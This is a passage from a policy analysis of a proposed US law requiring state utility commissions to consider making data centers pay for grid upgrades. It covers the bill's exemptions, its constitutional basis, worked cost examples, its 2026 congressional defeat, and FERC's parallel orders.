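A state could meet one of the last two conditions even if its commission had studied a similar rule and rejected it, or its legislature had voted one down. It also wouldn't matter how long ago this happened, whereas under PURPA's 2005 standard on time-based electricity prices, only proceedings and legislative votes from the previous three years counted.

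The exemption applies to one utility at a time. Virginia's 2025 proceeding would probably exempt Dominion, but wouldn't by itself exempt another utility in the state. The bill doesn't define "comparable" or appoint anyone to judge it, so states would mostly decide for themselves whether they qualified. Since utilities in most states have adopted or proposed large-load tariffs, much of the country could plausibly claim an exemption.

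The bill's standard is stricter than some of the state rules that would excuse a state from considering it. In the earlier example of a 300 MW site that closes after eight years, Virginia's exit fee covered less than a quarter of the unpaid cost of the wires. The federal standard would recover all of it, but Virginia's commission wouldn't have to explain why its own fee recovers less.

Considering the standard would cost governments little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3628, State Planning for Reliability and Affordability Act* (2025) examined a bill that would use PURPA similarly, by having states decide whether utilities need power plants that can run for at least 30 days without interruption. The office expected the bill to have no effect on the federal budget and to raise state commissions' administrative costs slightly, by less than the $103 million threshold in the law on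 unfunded federal mandates. It also found that the bill would impose no mandate on private companies.

The Ratepayer Protection Act would probably have similar costs, since it requires the same commissions to hold the same kind of hearing. It wouldn't directly bind data center companies either, because they would owe nothing under the standard until a state or a self-regulating utility adopted it.

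### Why Congress left the choice to the states

The Constitution limits what Congress can order a state agency to do. For PURPA, the main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission et al. v. Mississippi et al* (1982), usually called FERC v. Mississippi. Mississippi and its utility commission argued that the law exceeded Congress's power over interstate commerce and violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves some powers to the states. A federal district court agreed in 1981, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision.

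The justices easily settled the argument about commerce, since no state relies only on its own resources for electricity. They disagreed about whether Congress could tell a state commission what to do. The majority acknowledged that the Court had never explicitly approved a federal command that states make and enforce regulations. It didn't have to decide that issue, because PURPA required states only to consider the standards, and a state could avoid even this by no longer regulating utilities. The majority also reasoned that since Congress could have taken over the regulation of private utilities completely, it could take the milder step of letting states keep regulating on the condition that they consider federal proposals.

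Four of the nine justices in *FERC v. Mississippi* disagreed with this part of the decision. O'Connor, joined by two other justices, accepted that Congress had power over the subject but objected that PURPA would "conscript state utility commissions into the national bureaucratic army." Lewis Powell wrote separately that the law intruded on the states' administrative and judicial procedures.

The Court later held, in New York v. United States (1992), that Congress can't compel states to enact or administer a federal regulatory program. Courts would probably strike down a law that ordered commissions to adopt the data center standard, but a precedent more than 40 years old supports requiring commissions to consider it.

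The Constitution doesn't fully explain Congress's choice, though. Congress can regulate companies directly, as the GRID Act would, and under the majority's reasoning in 1982 it could also take over setting retail rates, which states have done for about a century. The must-consider form avoids a conflict with states over that role, but it also means that Congress can't promise any particular household protection from higher bills.

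### What states did with the 1978 standards

The first round of PURPA standards gives some idea of what to expect. By November 1981, the deadline for deciding on the rate standards, states had at least begun considering them for more than 98 percent of the utilities in an Energy Department survey. The table gives the results that *Conscripting State Regulatory Authorities in a Federal Electric Rate Regulatory Scheme* reports for seven standards. Most of the remaining cases were still undecided.

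| 1978 standard | Adopted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on cutting off service | 86% | 8% |
| Ending shared meters in new buildings | 81% | 10% |
| Keeping some advertising costs out of rates | 79% | 11% |
| Information for customers | 64% | 17% |
| Review of automatic price adjustments | 62% | 25% |
| Prices that vary by time of day | 50% | 12% |
| Cheaper rates for interruptible service | 49% | 13% |

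States were more willing to adopt rules about how utilities treat customers than rules about prices, partly because price rules required studies of each utility's costs. Twelve states missed the deadline for the price standards, and a few commissions waited for the Supreme Court's decision in the Mississippi case before finishing their work.

The Ratepayer Protection Act most closely resembles the 1978 cost-of-service standard, under which each class of customers should pay rates that reflect the cost of serving it "to the maximum extent practicable." States adopted that standard in 66 percent of cases. The new standard applies to an individual customer and omits the "practicable" qualification, so a commission that took it seriously would have less room to compromise.

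The adoption rate probably makes PURPA look more effective than it was. Some commissions would have based rates on cost anyway, and the figures don't separate them from commissions that changed their policy because of the law. Commissions that adopted the standard also used very different methods. They required figures based on the original cost of existing equipment for 50 utilities, marginal cost (the cost of supplying a little more electricity) for 24, and the change in cost from adding capacity for 27. The last method comes closest to the incremental cost in the new bill.

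Minnesota's commission declined to adopt the cost-of-service standard. Economists had told it that prices should equal marginal cost, but it found that nobody had settled how to measure marginal cost or turn it into rates. The District of Columbia's commission accepted the standard but postponed implementation, because it believed PURPA gave it broad discretion to delay a standard, phase it in, or adopt only part of it. A commission today could do the same with the data center standard and still report having adopted it.

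The federal government also put more effort into the first round than the new bill would require. The Energy Department distributed $29.4 million in grants, and in 1980 it took part in utility proceedings in eleven states, but its participation didn't guarantee adoption, as cases in Louisiana and Ohio showed. The Ratepayer Protection Act provides no money. However, states are already interested in the subject and face strong political pressure to protect households, so they might adopt the standard more often than they adopted time-of-day prices in 1981.

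Congress has added 15 standards to PURPA since 1978, including ones on fuel diversity, smart meters and credit for home solar power. A 2021 standard on electric vehicle charging requires states to consider rates that recover the marginal cost of delivering the electricity. PURPA therefore already included the idea of making a new kind of customer pay for the costs it adds before anyone proposed it for data centers.

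### A 300 MW campus in two states

Suppose the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and a developer planned identical 300 MW campuses in State A and State B. Neither state qualifies for an exemption, and the utility in each state owns its power plants. Both commissions would have to open a proceeding by the start of 2028 and decide by the start of 2029. State A adopts the standard, and State B declines it.

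If the developer signed both agreements in 2027, the bill would make no immediate difference. Both campuses would meet the definition of a large-load customer, but neither commission would have made its decision, so the old rules would apply. State A would later have to decide whether to impose new terms on the existing agreement. Developers would therefore have a reason to sign before a commission decides, and a slow commission would give them more time.

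Now suppose the developer signs in 2029. Each campus needs $900 million of new equipment: $50 million for a substation, $100 million for lines and $750 million for a power plant. Each utility plans to recover this over 30 years, which comes to $30 million a year before interest and profit.

In State A, the utility must obtain assurances or contributions covering the $900 million before it builds anything. In State B, the commission holds a hearing and concludes in writing that its existing tariff is good enough. Under that tariff, the campus also pays $30 million a year for the equipment, but it posts less collateral and its exit fee is only three years' payments. Both campuses close after eight years.

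| | State A adopts | State B declines |
|---|---|---|
| Paid over eight years | $240 million | $240 million |
| Owed on leaving | $660 million | $90 million |
| Left for other customers | $0 | $570 million |

Households in the two states get the same protection while the campuses are running. The $570 million difference appears only when the campuses close, and it would shrink if another customer took over the plant and the lines. The bill doesn't address whether State A's utility would then have to refund part of the developer's $660 million. Without a refund, the utility might collect twice for the same equipment, unless the commission used the extra money to lower other customers' rates.

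The difference could also be much smaller, because a state that declines the federal standard can still have its own strict tariff. State A could adopt the standard but accept a guarantee from a subsidiary with few assets. If the subsidiary went bankrupt, other customers would pay most of the $660 million.

### Which costs the standard would reach

The bill refers to "upgrades" without defining the word or listing particular costs, so any account of how it would apply to specific costs is an inference from its text and PURPA's definitions.

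The standard is easy to apply to a substation that serves only the data center. Utilities can already bill customers directly for such equipment, so the standard would change little where they do.

The standard could make the biggest difference when the utility builds a power plant, because state tariffs often recover only part of the cost. A new plant probably counts as an upgrade, since the bill mentions generation, but fuel and wages aren't costs of an upgrade. In the earlier example of a data center that cost $300 million a year to serve, $200 million went toward a new plant and lines. The standard would cover that $200 million, while recovery of the remaining $100 million would depend on the utility's ordinary rates.

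A utility might also buy the power from another company's plant under a long contract. The assurance clause refers to upgrades that the utility makes, so it might not cover a purchase contract, even one signed solely to serve the data center. If the data center left, the utility could still owe large payments under the contract, just as it could for a plant it had built. A commission could add such contracts to its own version of the rule.

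A state that adopted the standard could make a data center campus pay for only part of a regional transmission line. Suppose a campus makes a $400 million line necessary, and the regional formula that FERC approved assigns 20 percent of the cost to the local utility. The state could have the utility charge that $80 million to the campus instead of to all its customers. Other utilities would pay the remaining $320 million and pass it on to their own customers, some of them in other states. The campus's state commission has no authority over those utilities' rates. It probably couldn't order the local utility to collect the $320 million from the campus either, because the local utility never paid it.

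The standard almost certainly doesn't cover higher capacity market prices. When data centers raise an auction price, existing power plants earn more for capacity they already had, so there is no upgrade to charge for. PURPA's retail standards also exclude sales of electricity for resale, so the bill couldn't change how the auctions set prices. This is a serious limitation in PJM, where capacity prices are high.

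PURPA's definitions also create a technical problem in states such as Texas, where one company delivers the power and another sells it. The law defines an electric utility as an organization that sells electricity, and a rate as a charge connected with a sale to a consumer. A company that only owns wires may not fit the first definition, even though it builds the substations and lines. Texas could impose the same rule on such a company under state law, but PURPA might not require the state to consider it.

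### Upgrades that serve several customers

The standard applies to upgrades "necessary to serve" a large-load customer, a phrase that is hard to apply when other customers use the same equipment. Suppose a new line costs $100 million and can carry 400 MW, of which a campus will use 300 MW and a growing suburb 100 MW. Suppose also that without the campus, the utility would have built the same line four years later.

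A commission could reasonably charge the campus any of three amounts:

- $100 million, because the utility wouldn't be building the line now without the campus.
- $75 million, because the campus will use three-quarters of the line.
- About $24 million, because the campus only made the utility spend the money four years early. At 7 percent interest, $100 million four years from now is worth about $76 million today.

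The bill's word "full" supports charging the campus $100 million, and the word "incremental" supports charging it $24 million. If the campus paid $100 million, the suburb would get for free a line it was going to need anyway. If the campus paid $24 million, other customers would be no worse off than without the campus, provided the suburb grew as the utility expected. If the suburb didn't grow, they would be paying for a line only the campus needed. The 1978 standard on cost of service refers commissions to a separate part of PURPA on how to determine costs. The data center standard doesn't, so each commission would choose its own method.

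The phrase is even harder to apply to several data centers at once. Suppose three identical data centers apply together, and the existing grid has room for two. Serving all three requires a $90 million upgrade. If any one withdrew, the utility wouldn't need the upgrade, so each has an incremental cost of $90 million. Charging each its full incremental cost would bring in $270 million for a $90 million upgrade.

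The result is the opposite if the grid has room for only one of the three data centers and needs the same $90 million upgrade whether two or all three connect. The utility would still need the upgrade if any one of them withdrew, so each has an incremental cost of zero. A commission that examined them separately would charge them nothing and leave other customers to pay the $90 million, even though the three together make the upgrade necessary.

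A commission could avoid both results by studying the three applications as a group and dividing the $90 million among them. The bill doesn't prevent this, but it refers to the cost of serving "such large-load customer," in the singular, so a developer that disliked its share could argue that the standard requires a separate calculation for each customer. Data centers often cluster in the same places, so commissions would regularly face the problem of how to divide shared costs.

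## From near-unanimous House support to defeat in the Senate, June to September 2026

Members of Congress argued mostly about which customers the bill should cover and whether a standard that states could reject was worth passing. They spent little time on how to calculate incremental cost or divide the cost of a shared upgrade.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Result | Needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
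| June 24 | House energy subcommittee | Passed by voice vote | A majority |
| July 21 | House Energy and Commerce Committee | 52 to 0 | A majority |
| September 16 | Full House | 417 to 3 | Two-thirds of those voting |
| September 17 | Senate, request to pass the bill without a vote | One objection | No objections |
| September 30 | Senate, vote on taking up the bill | 57 to 43 | 60 votes |

No Republican cast a recorded vote against the bill at any stage. The outcome depended on Democrats, who mostly made the same criticism of the bill in both chambers but voted for it in the House and against it in the Senate.

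### The case for the bill

Evans and Castor supported the same bill for different reasons. Evans wants the United States to build data centers fast enough to stay ahead of China in AI, but without charging the public. In Sen. Jon Husted's *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026), a press release on the Senate version, Evans said it would be wrong to make his state's "families, farmers, and small businesses" pay for power plants that data centers need. Castor, who focused on household bills, told the full committee in July that electric bills had risen by more than 18 percent on average in a year and a half, and that people who struggle to pay them shouldn't also have to buy equipment for the world's richest companies (Castor, 2026). She didn't say how much of the increase was due to data centers, which would be hard to work out for most of the country.

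Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) also reports Husted's political argument for the bill. He warned that if Americans believed every new data center would raise their electricity bills, communities would reject projects, construction would slow and China would gain ground. By this reasoning, the bill would help the data center industry as well as households by removing a reason to oppose construction. That may be optimistic, since few of the opponents Gallup polled cited higher bills.

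The sponsors also presented the optional standard as a strength. Evans told the committee that the bill "does not impose a federal mandate" and instead gives states a standard to consider, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026). Castor said states could keep their own measures under the bill, including Virginia's minimum payments, a Minnesota conservation and weatherization fund that data centers pay into, and Kansas's incentives for data centers to cut their power use at peak times. Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who chairs the energy subcommittee, described the standard as a baseline, according to Quartz.

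This is a reasonable case for a modest bill. The bill would require states that had not acted to consider the problem, and states with strict rules would lose nothing.

But the sponsors often described a stronger bill than the one they had written. Castor told the committee that under the act "the data center pays for its own upgrades." Evans said on the House floor that data centers "must cover the full costs of any system updates they require" (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). Neither statement is true, because states can decline to adopt the bill's standard. This gave Senate Democrats their main objection.

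### Pallone's call for a moratorium

Some Democrats were lukewarm from the beginning. Senator Van Hollen, whose Power for the People Act would directly bind grid operators and data centers, called the Ratepayer Protection Act a step in the right direction that left "significant gaps" (Portuondo, 2026, *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*). Paul Tonko, who sponsored the House version of Van Hollen's bill, said it would be a mistake for Congress not to do more. Representative Jennifer McClellan of Virginia called the Ratepayer Protection Act a good first step and became a cosponsor in August.

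The subcommittee approved the bill on June 24 by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the full committee, overshadowed the vote by calling for a national moratorium on new data centers. He called the bill and the others before the subcommittee "not nearly enough" (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*). His opinion mattered because he was in line to run the committee if Democrats won the House in November. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the campaign for a moratorium with Senator Sanders, formally introduced a bill to impose one.

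Castor didn't support the moratorium but said she understood Pallone's position because local governments in New Jersey kept sending him resolutions against AI data centers. A spokesperson for Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, said a moratorium could slow American innovation while the country competes with China.

Pallone also supported the Ratepayer Protection Act, though during the House debate in September he called it "imperfect" and promised that it was only the beginning of Democrats' work on the subject. His two positions are compatible because a moratorium would stop new construction, while the bill deals with who pays for whatever companies do build. Supporting both makes particular sense for someone who doubts that a moratorium can pass, and many Democrats still disliked the idea in July.

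Environmental groups were less willing to compromise. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food & Water Watch wrote to lawmakers urging them to vote no. Food & Water Watch's *So-Called AI Data Center “Ratepayer Protection Act” is Egregious Handout* (2026) calls the legislation a "fig leaf" and says it would speed up construction and prioritize connecting data centers to the existing grid. Those complaints apply to the package of bills before the subcommittee, but the Ratepayer Protection Act itself contains nothing about permits or the order of connections. In August Food & Water Watch also objected, correctly, that the act covered only a narrow category of utility costs and ignored water supplies and pollution.

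Food & Water Watch also predicted that the act would encourage more data centers. Husted hoped for a similar result, saying that protecting ratepayers would keep communities from rejecting projects. He and the group largely agree that the bill would reduce local opposition, but they disagree about whether the country should want more data centers.

### The dispute over steel mills

Large technology companies mostly welcomed the bill in June. Microsoft endorsed it the week Evans and Castor introduced it, and Google followed on June 23. Google said the bill would help ensure that all data center operators "follow Google's lead." This suggests a commercial reason for its support, since a company that already plans to pay its full costs has little to lose from a rule that makes its competitors do the same.

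Amazon was more careful, supporting "the idea" behind the bill without endorsing the text. Meta, Oracle and xAI didn't respond to Portuondo's requests for comment. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, said on June 22 that it was still reviewing the details, but by the time of the subcommittee vote it supported the bill's approach.

The original bill also covered steel makers and other large industrial users. They objected, and committee leaders limited the bill to data centers just before the July vote. The American Iron and Steel Institute and the Industrial Energy Consumers of America endorsed the change, according to *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026). The steel group's president, Kevin Dempsey, said the change would let the industry keep investing in American manufacturing and jobs.

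Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, complained that the new definition singled out data centers and left ordinary Americans exposed to the cost of growth in other industries. As of July 22, neither Microsoft nor Google had publicly changed its position.

Levi's warning is in tension with the coalition's usual argument that data centers aren't to blame for higher electricity prices. If a new steel mill can raise other people's bills, so can a data center that uses the same amount of power at the same times.

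*Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users*, from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, makes the case for a broader bill without this problem. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, the former Virginia legislator who wrote it, accepts that large customers should pay for the upgrades they need. She argues that a steel mill, chip factory or chemical refinery drawing 100 MW would put the same demand on the grid as a data center. She wants Congress to apply the standard to all of them and put them in a separate rate class, so that customers in every industry pay the costs they create.

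The best reply is that data centers account for most of the new demand and much of the risk. PJM's capacity shortfall followed a surge in data center load, not in steelmaking. Some data center developers have asked several utilities to plan for the same project, which a steel company is probably less likely to do with a new mill. A state worried about mills could also cover them under its own rules, as Virginia did by setting a load-factor threshold instead of naming an industry.

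This reply justifies asking data centers for more collateral, but not letting other industries pay less for their upgrades. If a customer doesn't cover the cost of a $100 million line, its neighbors pay the same amount whether the line serves a data center or a steel mill. Cost recovery and financial assurances are separate clauses in the bill, so Congress could have applied cost recovery to every large customer and required the assurances only from data centers. If members wanted to help steel makers, they had little reason to do it by charging part of a mill's costs to nearby households.

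So Maldonado has the stronger argument in principle, but the narrower definition probably mattered little to households, because so much of the growth comes from data centers. It was also good politics, because it removed the manufacturers' opposition and the complaint it drew came from an industry that many voters already disliked.

### The House vote

The committee's 52 to 0 vote is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because members approved at least three other grid bills at the same meeting with no votes against, and several Democrats made clear that they saw the bill as a first step. Matsui (2026), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, called it a good starting point but "not enough," and Tonko asked for federal standards on data centers' air emissions and water use. Others were more enthusiastic, and Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Backs Bipartisan Bills to Protect Ratepayers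 from Data Center Price Hikes* presents the bill as a way to build data centers on terms that work for nearby families.

Guthrie had at one point hoped to get the bill through the House before the August recess (Davidson 2026, *House committee approves data center energy bill*), but there wasn't time. The delay may have helped him. Of the 35 Republican cosponsors, 21 signed between August 27 and September 10, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. Republicans in close races also pushed their leaders for a vote. Castor had told reporters in June that "populist anger" in Republican districts was driving the party's interest.

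In late August the University of Massachusetts at Amherst surveyed 1,000 people and found that 65 percent would oppose an AI data center in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Both of the bill's lead sponsors were at risk of losing their seats in November. The forecaster Inside Elections rated Evans's race as a toss-up and Castor's as leaning slightly Republican because Florida had redrawn its districts.

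Republican leaders brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of the members voting and allows no floor amendments. Democrats therefore had no chance to make the standard mandatory and could only accept or reject the text. With 420 members voting, the bill needed 280 votes and got 417.

The three who voted against it were Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Delia Ramirez of Illinois. News reports identified them as progressives but gave no reasons for their votes. Tlaib's *Rep. Tlaib introduces a bill to ban AI data centers* (2026) describes her July proposal to ban large AI data centers on federal land and remove those already there. She objects to noise, pollution and energy costs that she says rise by as much as 267 percent, far more than the few percent that studies of retail rates have found. Her proposal doesn't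 establish why she voted no, though an opponent of data centers in general might well dislike a bill that makes them easier to accept. Ocasio-Cortez, despite leading the campaign for a moratorium, was not among the three.

Many Democrats who voted yes described the bill to voters as real protection. Rep. Emanuel Cleaver's *Congressman Cleaver Votes for Legislation to Protect Missourians* (2026) says he voted to protect Missouri families from higher costs for energy and grid upgrades. Missouri's legislature had already passed a law requiring separate rates for large users, so the bill might have exempted the state's utilities from considering the standard.

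Independent observers expected much less from the bill. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would mostly reinforce the large-load tariffs that states were already adopting, Howland reported the day after the vote. Allison Clements, a FERC commissioner from 2020 to 2024, told Roll Call that the bill was a useful sign of bipartisan support for what states and local governments were doing, but that its direct effect was "more limited."

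The bill's generous exemptions make ClearView's assessment convincing. The bill would probably have had its largest effect in the 13 states where the Smart Electric Power Alliance found no existing or proposed large-load tariffs. But few of the states with the most data centers are likely to be among them, because utilities tend to write these tariffs when large customers start asking for power.

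### Two attempts in the Senate

The Senate had been less interested from the start. In June Mike Lee, the Utah Republican who chairs the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, said data center legislation wasn't a priority for his panel. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican and former state regulator, said FERC's June orders on connecting large customers gave everyone "a little bit of a breather," and that Congress would probably do nothing before the end of the year. Josh Hawley, whose own bill would push data centers off the grid, wanted the Senate to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act and wanted data center development halted until then.

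With only three weeks of Senate business left before the election, Husted asked the Senate on September 17, the day after the House vote, to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill immediately if no senator objects. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on Lee's committee, objected. He said the bill's standards were voluntary and that Congress should pass "real legislation, with real teeth."

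After blocking the optional standard, Heinrich asked the Senate that same afternoon to pass his own bill, which would require AI companies and other large customers to finance the grid infrastructure they need. Companies that paid for upgrades would get reliable transmission service in return. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, blocked the bill by objecting and called Heinrich's actions "Democrat obstruction."

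Majority Leader John Thune could still bring the House bill to the floor, but this required more than a simple majority. Senate rules set no general time limit on debate, so opponents can hold up most bills indefinitely unless three-fifths of the full Senate, or 60 of 100 senators, vote to end debate, a step known as cloture. On September 30 the Senate voted on whether to end debate on the motion to take up the bill, and it never voted on the bill itself.

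Republicans held 53 seats and needed seven Democratic votes. They got four, from Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Ossoff was up for reelection that fall, but Hassan and Warnock have no Senate election until 2028, so the need to win reelection doesn't explain every Democratic vote for the bill. Georgia may be a special case, because even an optional federal standard could have been useful there. Its legislature had failed to pass a bill on data centers' costs that year, and its electricity prices had risen faster than those of almost any other state.

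ClearView had predicted that the bill was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterm elections, and it was right.

### Relief or a messaging bill

Democrats who voted no said they agreed with the bill's goal. Dick Durbin of Illinois said data centers should pay for the grid upgrades they need, but that the bill "does nothing to establish this requirement" (Boudreaux, 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*). Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called the bill toothless and said Democrats wanted data centers to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim."

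Durbin described the text accurately. A state commission could hold its hearing, reject the standard and change nothing for households. Democrats could also reasonably worry that a weak law would use up the political pressure for a strong one. Cramer had already treated FERC's orders as a reason for Congress to wait, and a law called the Ratepayer Protection Act would have given senators a much better excuse for waiting.

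Still, some commissions would probably have adopted the bill's standard after considering it, as many did with a similar one from 1978.

Republicans emphasized the support the bill already had. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, wrote that "Republicans supported ratepayer relief and Senate Democrats stood in the way." Guthrie called the vote "politics at its worst" in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Blasts Senate Democrats for Failing to Protect Americans*.

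There is a good argument behind these complaints. Nearly everything Democrats said against the bill was about what it left out. The bill took no power away from states, didn't weaken any existing tariff, and would have left Congress free to pass something stricter later. Blocking it left ratepayers with neither a mandatory rule nor a federal standard for states to consider, which was worse for them unless a stronger law followed fairly soon. Simply changing "consider" to "adopt" couldn't achieve Schumer's goal, since Congress probably can't order state commissions to set particular rates. A mandatory bill would have to bind the companies directly or work through FERC, and the Senate had not agreed on how to do either.

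But state commissions would have had two years to decide whether to adopt the standard, and adopting it would have prevented some future increases instead of cutting current rates, so "relief" is the wrong word for what the bill offered. Husted went further and called the bill "the only path that we can take today" to lower electricity prices, though the standard wouldn't have affected capacity prices, which have already raised bills in his own state of Ohio. Barrasso's account also leaves out Moreno's objection to the mandatory alternative.

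### Why House Democrats had voted for it

Thune said that after such a lopsided House vote, it was hard to see why Senate Democrats would block the bill except to deny Republicans a win in an election year.

The election clearly mattered to the vote, which took place less than five weeks before the midterms. Roll Call ranked Husted as the most vulnerable senator, and his opponent, former senator Sherrod Brown, was attacking him for having supported data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor. Republicans took up the bill at Husted's request while he was trailing Brown, according to *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. A signing ceremony in October would have helped his campaign greatly, so Democrats had an obvious reason to prevent it.

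But this doesn't explain why House Democrats voted yes. They were trying to win the House, and Evans was also one of his party's most vulnerable members. If they had mainly wanted to deny Republicans a win, they would have had just as much reason to defeat the bill in the House, although that would have hurt Castor as well.

The rules of the two chambers explain more. House Democrats could have kept the bill from getting two-thirds, but Republicans could then have brought it back under ordinary rules and passed it with a simple majority. Voting no would have exposed Democrats to campaign ads without stopping the bill. In the Senate, 41 senators can block a bill for as long as they like, so Democrats could hold out for something stronger. Democrats who thought the bill was better than nothing but far too weak could sensibly vote yes in the House and no in the Senate.

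Democrats had also raised their objection before the Senate vote. Van Hollen pointed to the bill's gaps in June, Heinrich criticized it as voluntary before the House voted, and Pallone and Tonko made similar criticisms while supporting it. The election seems to explain the timing of the Senate vote better than the Democrats' position. Heinrich's objection had shown that the bill was in trouble, and Schumer said the day before the vote that Republicans were bringing up a bill they knew would fail. Holding the vote anyway gave Republicans a line of attack for the last weeks of the campaign.

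Senate Democrats can still be criticized for blocking debate. If their only objection was that the bill was too weak, they could have voted to take it up and then tried to amend it. The attempt might have failed, because a majority leader can prevent votes on amendments. House members had also left to campaign, so an amended bill had little chance of becoming law before the election. But a vote on an amendment would have forced Republicans to either accept a mandatory rule or oppose one on the record.

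Talks on energy permits gave Democrats who wanted binding terms another, larger bill in which to seek them, and so more reason to hold out. In June Shelley Moore Capito, the West Virginia Republican leading the talks, said data centers had not become part of them. By late July, Lee said that concerns about data centers' energy use were coming up in some conversations on permitting reform. Negotiators announced a permitting deal on September 30, the same day the Ratepayer Protection Act failed. Heinrich, Schumer and Durbin didn't publicly cite the talks as their reason for voting no.

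## What the federal energy regulator did in parallel, June to November 2026

While Congress debated a standard for state regulators, FERC was working on costs those regulators can't control, mainly wholesale power prices and each utility's share of the cost of regional transmission lines.

### The Energy Department's request

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for national rules on connecting large customers. It covered sites of 20 MW or more and recommended that each pay the full cost of the network upgrades it needed, according to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case. Wright also asserted that FERC has authority, which it had historically avoided using, over large customers' connections to the interstate transmission system. State regulators objected to that claim.

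FERC collected more than 3,500 pages of comments and could have written a national rule, but on the eve of its June meeting it took the rule off the agenda and opened six separate cases, one for each grid operator it regulates. In a statement attached to the order for PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, explained that regions differ too much for a single rule and that rules take too long. FERC began work in 2021 on a rule about connecting power plants, and in June 2026 companies still hadn't finished complying with it.

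The six regions account for nearly two-thirds of the demand under FERC-regulated rates. FERC left the national proposal open so it could deal with other areas later. For now, the orders don't apply to states without a regional grid operator, such as Georgia.

Commissioner Judy Chang warned that separate cases also restrict informal conversations between FERC and interested parties, including state regulators, so FERC will depend more on what those parties file. White & Case adds that following six cases at once could be difficult, and that comments on a national rule may not be enough evidence to change a particular region's rules.

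### What the June orders would change

FERC issued the six orders on June 18. In the PJM order, it provisionally found that PJM's rules appear to be "unjust and unreasonable," which is the legal test for replacing them. PJM and the companies that own its transmission lines had 60 days to defend the rules or explain how they would fix them. The orders did not themselves change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

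This process is still stronger than the one in the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would let states reject the bill's standard. If FERC finds a grid operator's rules unjust, it can impose new ones. Commissioner David LaCerte told the operators he was prepared to "play jurisdictional hardball" if they didn't submit adequate proposals.

FERC suggested defining a large customer as a new commercial or industrial site with peak demand of at least 50 MW that connects at more than 69 kilovolts. The definition would include steel mills, which House leaders removed from the Ratepayer Protection Act in July. It would leave out sites that share a grid connection with a power plant, because FERC was already handling those for PJM in another case.

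The order contains two main protections for other customers. First, PJM would publish in one searchable place how much demand large customers want to add in each zone, which upgrades each request requires, and what those upgrades are expected to cost. States had asked for this information. At a meeting with FERC in February, the head of Iowa's commission said that if states can't see what drives transmission costs, "we can't assign the cost to the causer."

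The requirement would cover only upgrades that individual transmission owners plan locally. FERC reasoned that regional planning already has its own rules on openness. But PJM's current postings list load growth as a reason for a project without identifying which projects large customers made necessary, so a state might still struggle to find out how much of a regional line is due to data centers.

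The second protection is a cost recovery agreement. A data center usually gets transmission service through a utility or another power supplier, and that supplier would promise a minimum payment toward the transmission owner's yearly costs. The minimum would depend on how many megawatts the supplier requested. The supplier would also post financial security, but it could count any security the data center had already posted under a retail contract.

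State tariffs already require minimum payments, but these mainly protect customers of the utility that serves the data center. Other utilities and cooperatives use the same transmission system, and the data center's minimum payments may never reduce what those utilities and cooperatives owe for it. The Kansas commission told FERC that its tariff protects retail customers in the state but can't protect them if the region builds lines for large customers elsewhere who never arrive.

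FERC also wants PJM to discourage speculative requests. It suggested a nonrefundable application fee, financial commitments that grow as a study proceeds, and a requirement to disclose similar requests for the same customer. A lot of money depends on this screening. AES Ohio, for example, forecasts 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak, but some of that demand may never appear.

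Data centers with signed agreements have less to worry about. FERC said it didn't intend to disrupt existing deals and asked for proposals on how to phase in the changes.

### A data center that never arrives

Suppose a transmission owner has costs of $500 million a year and its customers use 5,000 MW, so they pay $100,000 per MW. A rural cooperative that uses 200 MW pays $20 million. A utility then requests 500 MW for a data center, and the transmission owner builds upgrades that cost another $60 million a year.

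| | Charge per MW | Cooperative's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrades | $100,000 | $20.0 million |
| The data center arrives and everyone pays the average | $101,818 | $20.4 million |
| It never arrives, and there is no agreement | $112,000 | $22.4 million |
| It never arrives, but its utility pays for 500 MW anyway | $101,818 | $20.4 million |
| The data center pays for the whole upgrade | $100,000 | $20.0 million |

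The agreement prevents about $2 million of the $2.4 million increase. The other $400,000 comes from averaging the cost of the upgrade with the cost of the older system, and the cooperative has to pay it even if the data center runs at full power for decades.

This example assumes the minimum payment equals the full charge for 500 MW. FERC asked what the minimum should be, and a smaller one would protect the cooperative less. Chang has also argued that a promised payment may not be enough if nobody has compared it with the cost of serving the data center.

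### Who pays for network upgrades

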